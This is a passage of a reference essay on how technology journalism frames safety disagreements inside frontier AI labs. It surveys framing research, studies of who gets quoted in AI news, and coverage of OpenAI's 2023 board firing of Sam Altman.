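# How technology journalism frames internal disagreements about AI safety

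## What lab insiders disagree about and how news framing is studied

People who work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, disagree among themselves about how dangerous their work is and what to do about it. Much of the argument is private. Outsiders learn of it when a researcher resigns, staff sign an open letter or a board tries to remove a chief executive. They rely mainly on journalists, who choose which parts to report. Scholars of political communication call the pattern of such choices a frame. They have studied frames for decades in news about elections, wars and climate change, and their methods can be applied to coverage of AI companies with some adjustment.

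### Four questions in dispute

Insiders who share a fear of AI can still disagree about what follows from it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade but remained on the staff, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building, as the blogger paddo recounted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). People like these disagree on four main questions.

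One disagreement is about how soon AI will do AI research and how much that will speed progress. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. Coxon gave it as his reason for leaving, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. People who share his view argue that progress is already fast and already depends on AI tools, and that tools better than humans at mathematics will become better at the rest of research too. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, answered in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that human bottlenecks will persist and AI remains weak in intuition and creativity, so the gains will be real but far smaller than many insiders expect.

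Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and insiders disagree about whether current methods will work on much more capable systems. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human, and is not clearly on track to find one. Others think developers can extend today's methods step by step, testing them on each generation of models before building the next, without a complete plan in advance. Which view is right depends largely on whether failures will appear while models are still weak enough for people to catch and correct them.

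Lab insiders disagree about whether a careful company should race. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said neither was acting responsibly in racing towards self-improving AI. Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that those who stay keep building because they expect rivals to move faster. On that reasoning, a careful company that stops gives up its influence and slows nobody else down.

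The remaining question is who should be able to stop a project. Coxon thinks private companies should not decide alone, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. The opposing view is that the companies should keep the decision, because their staff understand the models best and a government may act too late or for political reasons.

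The argument over pace is older than these events. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and used computers to analyze millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates they found was over whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

The questions about self-improvement and alignment are about what will happen, and events will eventually settle them. The questions about racing and stopping concern what people ought to do, and two people who make the same predictions can answer them differently. paddo concluded from Amodei's reply that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That may be nearly true of Amodei and Coxon, but it is plainly untrue of the wider argument, since Lambert thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He does take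 seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### What a frame is

Robert Entman, a political communication scholar then at Northwestern University, wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular reading of the matter. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. He listed four functions of frames: defining a problem, diagnosing its causes, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. In his example, reporters using the cold war frame in American foreign news treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a text need not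 perform all four.

A reporter covering a resignation over AI safety has the same choices. The reporter can define the problem as a dangerous product, which suggests tests or regulation as the remedy, or as a company that cannot keep its staff, which suggests better management.

What a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. They described the programmes accurately in two ways, by lives saved or by deaths. When the description counted lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the programme certain to save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Only 22 per cent chose the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die.

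Entman argued that a journalist can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. He distinguished scattering a few opposing facts through a story from giving a second interpretation equal prominence. For example, a story about a chief executive's bad week keeps that frame even if it quotes a researcher on alignment in the twelfth paragraph.

In content analysis, researchers systematically code a defined sample of texts and count their features, which shows what journalists published. Readers bring their own beliefs, so a frame in a text may not affect them, and researchers need experiments to find out how coverage affects an audience.

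### Strategy frames and issue frames

Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, communication scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, drew the distinction that fits lab disputes most closely, between strategy frames and issue frames. *News Frames, Political Cynicism, and Media Cynicism* (Cappella and Jamieson, 1996) took up the complaint that journalists attend to "the game and strategy of politics rather than social problems and their solution". A strategy frame, as their 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism* describes it, covers who is ahead, who is behind, and which tactics a candidate needs to get or stay ahead. An issue frame covers the problem itself, including what the parties propose and what would follow. In an early experiment, they gave 276 people television or newspaper reports on the same Philadelphia mayoral race, with an issue version and a strategy version of each, according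 to The Daily Pennsylvanian (1993).

Some later researchers split the strategy frame in two. In *The framing of politics as strategy and game*, Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2012) put opinion polls, winners and losers, and the language of sport and war under the game frame, and tactics, motives, personality and style under the strategy frame. Others use the two terms interchangeably. The broad sense, which covers both, suits company news, which reports valuations, departures and rivalries instead of polls and election nights and tends to discuss who is winning and people's motives in the same paragraph.

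Aalberg and colleagues also collected explanations of why reporters like this frame. A strategy story is quicker to write on deadline and takes fewer resources than researching a complicated policy. It lets reporters look independent without taking a side. It also protects them from spin, and the political scientist John Zaller proposed that the harder campaigns try to control the story, the harder journalists look for a different one. These reasons plausibly apply to AI companies, which have press offices and whose disputes are unusually technical. A reporter who can't judge whether an alignment method works can still confirm by phone who has left and who is angry about it.

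Counts of these frames may not be comparable across studies because researchers code them differently. Some assign each article a single dominant frame, while others record every frame present. An article with one line about a power struggle can count as strategy coverage in a study that records every frame, but only as issue coverage in one that records the dominant frame.

### Whose views count, and how much

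Reporters also have to decide whose opinions to include. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of voices in news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate. Under this hypothesis, journalists include outside critics when people in power are already voicing similar criticism.

W. Lance Bennett tested it on the New York Times between January 1983 and October 1986, when Congress and the Reagan administration were fighting over money for the contras, the rebels trying to overthrow Nicaragua's left-wing government. Of the 889 opinions on the policy he found in the paper's news stories, 604 came from US government institutions and 139 from domestic sources outside government, including some presidential candidates. A majority in the House of Representatives resisted the administration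 for three years, but this opposition collapsed in 1986 under a campaign accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Critics outside government then almost disappeared from the paper too, although polls had shown that a solid majority of the public agreed with them.

Bennett did not think it wrong in itself for journalists to give officials the larger voice, since voters elect them. He made exceptions for cases in which official debate shuts out a stable majority opinion or officials' conduct raises doubts about its propriety. Applying the indexing hypothesis to AI companies stretches it, because nobody elected the executives of a frontier lab and the democratic justification for deferring to them is missing. Journalists could easily defer to them anyway. If they do, coverage of AI's dangers should widen when senior lab staff disagree in public and narrow when they agree or keep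 quiet, whatever independent researchers are finding at the time. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of news about the US crisis with Libya, qualifies this prediction. Journalists there seem to have sought out foreign sources to contradict the dominant policy, and to have played up some American elites while neglecting others.

Reporters usually give both sides of a disagreement roughly equal space. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) showed how this can mislead. The study examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to the warming, 52.65 per cent gave about equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural variation explains all of it. Another 35.29 per cent carried both views but stressed the human contribution, which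 came closest to the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science. The remaining stories stressed doubt or gave only the case for human influence. Boykoff and Boykoff called the result informational bias, more commonly known as false balance.

They applied the same test to 367 stories about what to do, and counted 78.20 per cent as balanced between cautious and urgent action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that journalists had misrepresented the science but objected to extending the test to action, arguing that what society ought to do is a separate question from what the science says.

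That objection is fairly strong in the case of AI. Coverage is falsely balanced only if it departs from a body of evidence or expert agreement, and nothing comparable to the climate panel's reports exists on self-improvement or alignment. Equal space for Hubinger and Lambert may reflect the state of opinion. Experts have no special authority to settle questions about racing or who may stop a project, so the ordinary case for hearing both sides applies there.

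### The substance checklist

Five questions help in judging whether a story conveys a disagreement or only announces one:

1. What claim is in dispute?
2. What evidence does each side give?
3. What does the other side reply?
4. What decision depends on the answer?
5. What interests do the speakers have?

The substance checklist was made for this reference as a reading aid, and no published study uses it. Before it could serve as a research measure, at least two people would need to apply it separately and mostly agree, as Boykoff and Boykoff did 93 per cent of the time in their trial coding.

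An invented case shows how it works. Joan Tarrant, a safety researcher, resigns from an AI company called Larkfield. In a strategy frame, the story might run:

> Joan Tarrant, one of Larkfield's most senior researchers, quit on Monday in the heaviest blow yet to chief executive Martin Hale. Two people close to the company said she had lost a long fight with the product team over computing budgets. Rivals are already courting her colleagues, weeks before Larkfield asks investors for new money.

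In an issue frame, the same event might read:

> Joan Tarrant resigned from Larkfield on Monday, saying that the software meant to catch misbehaviour in its next AI model had missed 12 of the 40 faults her team planted. Larkfield replied that she had tested an early version and that the current one missed two. The board will vote on Friday on whether to start training the model in January or wait three months for an outside evaluator to repeat the test.

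| Question | Strategy version | Issue version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim in dispute | No: a quarrel over budgets, with no claim about safety | Yes: whether the software catches enough faults |
| 2. Evidence | No | Yes: two sets of test results |
| 3. Reply | No | Yes: she tested an early version |
| 4. Decision | No: investors appear, but nothing hangs on who is right | Yes: the board's vote on when to train |
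| 5. Interests | Yes: the lost budget fight and the coming search for money | No |
| Score | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Every sentence in the strategy version could be true and well sourced, yet a reader could finish it without learning that Tarrant thinks the software does not work. The issue version leaves out that she had just lost a fight with colleagues and that Larkfield needs good news for investors, and both are reasons to look harder at the test figures.

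A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. Lambert thinks that life inside the labs distorts researchers' judgement, and that being right so often about AI has made them overconfident about self-improvement, but he argues against their forecast on separate grounds.

A story can answer all five questions on the checklist and still be wrong, for instance if the company's second test never took place. A four-line alert sent minutes after a resignation can't be expected to answer all five.

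### When character is the substance

If Tarrant had instead accused Hale of telling the board that the software had passed when he knew it had failed, the dispute would be about Hale's honesty. The evidence would be the test report and the meeting minutes, and the board would be deciding whether to keep him. A story about Hale's character, including what former colleagues say about his honesty, would be the issue story.

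Such disputes matter a great deal at frontier labs because outsiders can seldom check the facts. The company holds the models and most of the test results, so directors, regulators and investors rely on what its leaders tell them. If a chief executive misreports one test, all their other assurances become less credible, including those that may be correct.

News scholars have allowed for this. Aalberg and colleagues note that Thomas Patterson's 1993 study of American campaign coverage, which sorted stories into game and policy, counted "leadership problems" as policy. Bennett's exception for doubtful official conduct is similar, because when the propriety of the people in charge is in question, reporters can no longer let those people's own account limit the story.

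An honest inquiry into a leader's truthfulness and a piece of office gossip can use the same anecdotes, which makes them hard for readers to tell apart. The difference is whether a detail bears on a disputed claim. If the board wants to know whether the software works or whether Hale lied about it, his shouting in meetings is irrelevant, but the false account of a safety test he once gave an earlier board matters a good deal. A reporter who has that fact should still give readers the documents and Hale's reply.

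## Who gets quoted: counts of sources and themes in AI news

If journalists index their coverage of AI companies to the views of powerful insiders, most of the people they quote should be insiders. Hanna Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a firm that works on the politics of technology, tested something close to this in *Selective Perspectives* (2024). She took a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and recorded everyone the reporters quoted or mentioned, along with the sector each person worked in. Commercial technology companies employed 67 per cent of the people quoted and 61 per cent of those mentioned. Civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups, accounted for 6 per cent and 3.5 per cent. The reporters wrote most often about Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and named OpenAI and Google more than any other organisations.

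Barakat's figure of 67 per cent for industry is close to the share of opinions that came from US government institutions in Bennett's sample of news about the contras. Bennett counted opinions and Barakat counted people, so the similarity means little. Still, companies seem to hold roughly the same place in AI news that officials held in Bennett's sample.

Nobody has established what the right share of quotes would be. A story about a new chatbot will quote the company that made it, and events can shift the counts in a three-month sample. Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, which probably raised the count for both him and Altman. A few reporters' contacts can also affect the counts. Cade Metz, who covers AI for the Times, said in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* that he was essentially the only reporter on the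 subject there when ChatGPT appeared.

The bigger difficulty for studying safety disputes is that people in industry disagree with each other. A scheme like Barakat's would count both Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger as industry voices, and Jacob Coxon too until he resigned. A newspaper could quote only lab staff and still give a full account of the argument over alignment, or it could reach 67 per cent industry voices by quoting chief executives about their products.

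### How outsiders appear

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barakat also read the articles closely to see how reporters presented people from outside the industry. Reporters generally relied on company staff to explain what a system could do, and called them experts. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was called an "outside expert". Reporters tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they were claiming. One article mentioned unnamed "civil society groups and academics" only to report their warning that rivalry with China could weaken regulation.

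Some stories quoted outsiders but focused on someone else. Barakat's example is a report on X, Musk's social network, which had sued a group that studies hate speech on the platform and lost. The reporter quoted the group's chief executive on the right to do research, then moved on to Musk's other lawsuits.

She found little explanation of the technology either. The word "chatbot" or its plural occurred 180 times in the sample, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" together occurred fewer than 20 times. A good writer can explain a safety dispute without either technical term, but the gap suggests that the articles included little about how the systems work. Readers need some of that explanation to follow an argument about whether a test would catch a model misbehaving.

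Finally, Barakat thought that reporters cast some actors as benevolent and others as threatening. Her examples included Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, and humans against machines. Such casting would distort the disagreement among lab staff by presenting a dispute within each company as a contest between companies. Coxon, for example, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and criticised both.

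This is her least secure finding, because she did not count how often the casting occurred and her essay illustrates it with an article about robot teachers. A much larger count gives it little support for the press as a whole. The media-monitoring company Carma evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025, from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic 4 per cent, and that Anthropic's emphasis on safety brought it no substantial advantage in tone. Tone is a crude measure of who is cast as the hero, though, and the Times in early 2024 may have differed from the world's press a year later.

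### Industry sources before ChatGPT

Reporters relied on companies for AI news well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* puts the sample at 760 articles. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. The products ranged from smartphones to running shoes and sex robots, which suggests how freely companies were using the term AI.

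Industry also supplied a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). This study and Barakat's cover different countries and different kinds of newspaper, so comparing them doesn't show that industry's share doubled. The one-third figure is also slightly uncertain, because the institute's announcement gives it as a share of articles, while Nielsen has since described it as a share of individual sources.

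Brennen thought money was part of the explanation, because publishers had been cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology. A general reporter with an afternoon to write about a new AI product has the company's announcement and its press office to work from.

Nielsen returned to the subject some years later as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. His article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, conducted by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors. Most of the studies found a sharp rise in the volume of AI news and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The article also cites researchers in Canada who found that journalists there covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Most of this research predates the boom that ChatGPT set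 off in late 2022.

Nielsen, partly summarising his own work, concluded that the news often takes industry claims at face value. He also acknowledged the opposite complaint. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented what she calls "AI panic", journalism that emphasises extinction risk and draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Both complaints can be true, because an uncritical reporter can repeat a founder's promise that AI will cure diseases, and later the same founder's warning that it could end the world, without explaining why anyone should believe either claim.

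### Hype or inevitability

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen are less convinced that journalists have hyped AI. They examined the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, they argue that reporters were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but also described tension and uncertainty, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what would happen. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change appeared in all three papers.

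The papers shared a belief that AI is certain to transform society and that only the direction of the change is open. Magalhães and Smit call this "open-ended technological inevitability". Magalhães still faults the coverage. He argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists served the interests of large technology companies, and that they should have given more room to people who want to resist the way companies are deploying AI.

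That criticism matters for two of the questions that divide lab insiders, whether a careful company should race and who should be able to stop a project. If reporters treat AI's arrival as inevitable, both questions seem pointless, and someone who resigns over them seems to be objecting to something no one can change. Entman's fourth function of a frame is to suggest a remedy, and the only remedy this frame allows is adaptation. The predictions about self-improvement and alignment are less affected, because a reporter can treat AI as inevitable and still ask whether it will be safe.

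Companies have the power to push AI into people's lives, as Magalhães concedes, so a reporter who calls AI hard to avoid may be right. Reporters distort the story by leaving out decisions that people could still make differently, such as whether to start training a model.

### Sources and tone

Counts of speakers and judgements of tone are more useful together. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) combined them in *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs of AI dominated. Checks on a subset generally showed high agreement between the coders.

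Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The researchers then asked whether the people cited had a stake in the product under discussion. They counted company staff as having a stake, along with university researchers who were building the product they described.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% |
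| Invested people and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% |

A story's subject could easily determine whom the reporter quotes, so this does not prove that adding a critic makes a story more critical. A reporter covering a launch calls the company, while one investigating a failure calls the people it harmed. The sample also includes opinion writing, such as a Washington Post article by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team. A critic's column may cite no one from industry, which would put it in the bottom row.

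The emphasis also varied by newspaper. Benefits dominated in 58 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's articles, against 38 per cent at the New York Times and 29 per cent at the Washington Post. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38 per cent at the New York Times still stressed costs, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves, compared with 7 per cent at the Journal.

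Of the groups counted, former employees are the closest to the insiders who resign over safety. They appeared in 32 articles, 56 per cent of which stressed costs. Politicians and other government sources appeared in 35, 63 per cent of which stressed costs. Articles citing activists were the most critical, but there were only eight. The groups overlap, since one article can cite several kinds of people, and the numbers are small. Still, they suggest that articles citing former employees differ from those citing current ones, which is a reason to count the two separately.

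The same pattern may well not hold for extinction risk. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year in which only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared except when a writer was complaining about it. Their invested sources were mostly people saying that a product worked. Someone like Hubinger is an invested source describing an enormous harm, and neither "positive" nor "negative" captures what he thinks about the company he has chosen to stay at.

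Reporters disagree about how to treat AI executives. Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter on AI and Silicon Valley, told The Objective that Amodei believes his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will be lost, though he may be mistaken. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also works in public relations, replied in effect that AI companies have every incentive to mislead. Whether or not the executives are sincere, a reporter still has to find out what the forecast is based on.

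### Which dangers reach the page

Two large studies by the same researchers measure how much of the coverage of AI's harms concerns extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 through GDELT, a database of online news. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described effects of AI, summarise the harmful effects and sort them into categories. They found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one harm.

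About half of the articles (50.6 per cent) covered what the researchers called societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which included extinction, loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.24 per cent, or about 1,180 articles. That is fewer than 3 per cent of the 42,853 AI-related articles the team had collected.

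The share of articles mentioning existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent, and lowest in Africa. It varied about as much by outlets' politics as by region. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned these risks in 9.1 per cent of their articles, and those with a left-wing bias in 6.8 per cent.

A model did the sorting, not especially well. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on 1,060 summaries, it scored 0.60, where 1 would mean it found every case and never mislabelled one. They therefore reported only the six categories in which it caught at least 70 per cent of cases, and dropped the other six. These included AI governance, so the study has no figure for one of the subjects lab insiders argue about most.

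*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, focused on six countries and used a different list of seven risks, on which the model did much better (0.90). One category covered the safety failures and limitations of AI systems themselves. It appeared in 21.4 per cent of Israeli articles that reported a harm and 20.0 per cent of American ones. The leading categories were social and economic damage and deliberate misuse. Social and economic damage appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones.

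In their coverage of AI safety, left-leaning American outlets described present weaknesses, such as how easily people can get round ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about future systems that might escape control or annihilate humankind. Allaham and colleagues offer these as examples and did not count them, and outlets rated as right-biased supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. If the split is real, though, readers on each side hear about only one kind of risk and miss the alignment debate over how far today's failures prepare developers for future models.

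The two studies draw on the same database and the same months, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both lost most of their material to paywalls and dead links. In the six-country study, the team retrieved only 17.5 per cent of the articles it wanted, so the results mostly describe free news. The newspapers that do much of the original reporting on frontier labs are probably under-represented.

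### What business framing includes and omits

Economic framing is the most common theme across this research. Business framing, the narrower term, treats AI as a matter of companies, products and markets. Brennen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that business framing presents AI mainly as a private commercial concern, which makes public action seem irrelevant.

Later counts also show a focus on business in other places. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) sorted 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. The largest category, at 33 per cent, was "strategy and positioning", which covers what companies plan to do with AI and is unrelated to the strategy frame. Of all the articles, 47 per cent were positive and 21 per cent negative. Business news was bound to fill a sample chosen for that subject, but the sample does show which business questions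 journalists preferred. According to the GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*, business channels on American cable television mentioned OpenAI and Altman more than general news channels did, except that Fox Business and CNN were almost level.

Business framing is a reasonable way to report a company's results. Its effect on coverage of a safety dispute depends on the kind of business story the reporter writes, as the invented case of Joan Tarrant's resignation from Larkfield illustrates.

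A product story would lead with the model, giving its expected release date, what customers will be able to do with it and the company's statement that it takes safety seriously. Tarrant's resignation would appear lower down as a complication for the launch. The reader would not learn that the directors could still delay training, or what the test had found.

A funding story would focus on how her departure affects Larkfield's valuation. The reporter would mention the investors, other recent departures and perhaps the price of the last share sale. This version supplies Larkfield's motive, which the issue version left out, but it measures a fault by what it would cost the people buying shares. A danger that falls mainly on the public has no obvious place in the story unless somebody is likely to sue.

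The race story is the most misleading, and also the closest to the real argument. In it, a reporter would write that Larkfield could lose its lead over its rivals, or the United States its lead over China, by waiting three months for an outside test. This is the main reason insiders give for staying and building, so the reader does hear one side's case. But the reporter presents it as a background fact, when lab staff dispute whether rivals would rush ahead and whether governments could slow all of them together. A reporter who leaves out that dispute treats the need to race as settled without telling readers that anyone questions it.

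Business reporters are not necessarily softer on AI companies. The Wall Street Journal was the most positive of the three papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, but it used no more hype than the others, and some of its articles mainly attacked hype. Investors lose money when a product doesn't work, so a financial paper has a good motive to check whether it does. It has less motive to investigate harms that would come after investors have sold their shares, or that would kill everyone.

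### What these counts cannot measure

Counting quotations shows who got to speak. Florin Zai, Tobias Rohrbach and Regula Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, call this "standing" and distinguish it from framing. Stories with similar sources can be framed very differently, as the two versions of the Larkfield story show. Every source in both comes from industry, so a count like Barakat's would give them the same score, though only the issue version explains the dispute.

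Quoting more outside voices would not necessarily have helped. A campaigner who calls the resignation alarming increases civil society's share of sources but doesn't help readers understand the dispute. An independent tester who could say whether missing 12 of 40 faults is a bad result would help much more, but would increase that share by the same amount.

Another problem is that most researchers analyzed only headlines or parts of articles because AI news grew so quickly after ChatGPT, as Vicsek and colleagues point out. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, measured anxiety about AI in 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers. A headline can show alarm but has no room for evidence and a reply, so studies of this kind provide almost no information about whether reporters explained an argument.

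All the samples also end before 2026. Vicsek's articles stop in June 2022, Magalhães and Smit's in September 2023, Barakat's in March 2024, Allaham's in October 2024, and Carma's and the Danish researchers' at the end of 2025. None of the samples includes coverage of Coxon's resignation or of the lab employees' appeal to the US government in July 2026. If Bennett's hypothesis applies to AI companies, the older figures understate how much dissent readers now see. Testing that would require samples from before and after these events, coded in the same way, which these studies don't provide.

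There also appears to be no published content analysis that covers safety disputes inside AI companies as a group. A sample of 104 articles covers one case, the 2026 trial in Musk v. Altman. *Framing Generative AI*, published in Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly in January 2026, examines quoted sources and responsibility in American elite media, but its subject is the effects of generative AI on society in general.

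The closest thing to a study of this subject is Andrea Horvathova's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*. She examined British news coverage that presented AI as a threat to human existence, asking who promoted that story and whose views were missing. She used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language supports some people's power over others, which doesn't produce frequencies. As the title suggests, she approached the threat as a story that certain people had an interest in telling. Who has such an interest is a fair question, and it corresponds to the fifth item on the checklist. The first four items, which concern what the insiders claim and whether the evidence supports them, remain uncounted.

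## Governance fights at OpenAI: the 2023 firing and the 2026 trial

Even without counts, anyone can compare the news stories about a single dispute with the documents. OpenAI is the best case for this. Its directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within five days, so reporters had to explain what happened with very few facts. In 2026, several of the people involved testified about it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

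OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. The board's duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. That duty took priority over investors' interests, and the independent directors held no shares.

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman was leaving. According to OpenAI (2023), the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their work. They gave no example and did not mention safety or the speed of development as a reason. Four directors had made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and the other three came from outside the company: Helen Toner of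 Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

### The first explanations

Within a day of the firing, people were comparing Altman to Steve Jobs, whom Apple pushed out in 1985. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, quoted the investor Ron Conway, who called the firing irresponsible and a "Board coup". They retold the Jobs story at length and predicted a second act for Altman, who returned to OpenAI within days.

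They then described what they called a leading early theory. Someone with direct knowledge had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to sell products and how to reduce harm. Lichtenberg and Ivanova linked this to a larger dispute between "accelerationists", who want AI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it could destroy humanity. Near the end of the article, they also pointed out that OpenAI's directors, unlike Apple's, did not work for shareholders, which considerably weakens the comparison with Jobs.

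By the end of the month there were more theories, which Mathew Ingram collected in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). Reuters had suggested that a research result called Q*, in which a model did basic maths without outside help, might have played a part, although other sources soon doubted it. The New York Times and others described a feud between Altman and Toner, who had written an academic paper that he thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. Ingram treated the feud as a small version of the argument over whether to build AI slowly or fast. He quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the drama came from an attempt to slow AI down but would speed it up.

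Ingram also misquoted the board. He put "less than candid" in quotation marks, where the directors had written "not consistently candid". The difference is small, but "consistently" made the complaint about a habit. It is also the word that later testimony did most to explain.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to quit unless Altman got his job back, and more than 700 signed it within three days. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

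Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, writing in The Atlantic, looked for the causes of the firing in OpenAI's business. According to Ingram, they described how the release of ChatGPT a year earlier had widened an ideological rift inside the company. One of their sources thought OpenAI could no longer present itself as an idealistic research lab once it had customers to serve. This explanation doesn't require a villain, and it fits an organisation whose founders had put a charity in charge of a fast-growing business.

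The GDELT Project found that the firing produced the year's largest burst of mentions of OpenAI or Altman on American cable news. The count doesn't measure what people said about them, but it suggests that attention peaked in the days when the directors had explained almost nothing.

### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not their report (OODA Loop, 2024). The lawyers concluded that the old board's statement had given its reasons accurately. They found that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that worries about safety, the speed of development or the company's finances had not prompted the decision. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and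 without letting Altman respond.

The lawyers found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) reported this as a finding that the board should not have fired him, although by the lawyers' account the directors were free either to fire him or to keep him.

The summary is useful evidence, but OpenAI published it under the chief executive it cleared, and outsiders can't compare it with the full report. Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who hired the firm, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

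On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said Altman had spent years "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases lying outright to the board, according to Fortune (2024). She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he claimed to have no financial interest in the company. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these were working.

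Her ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. Staff reportedly saw the release as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. Her example about safety processes is much more serious, because the board existed to oversee safety.

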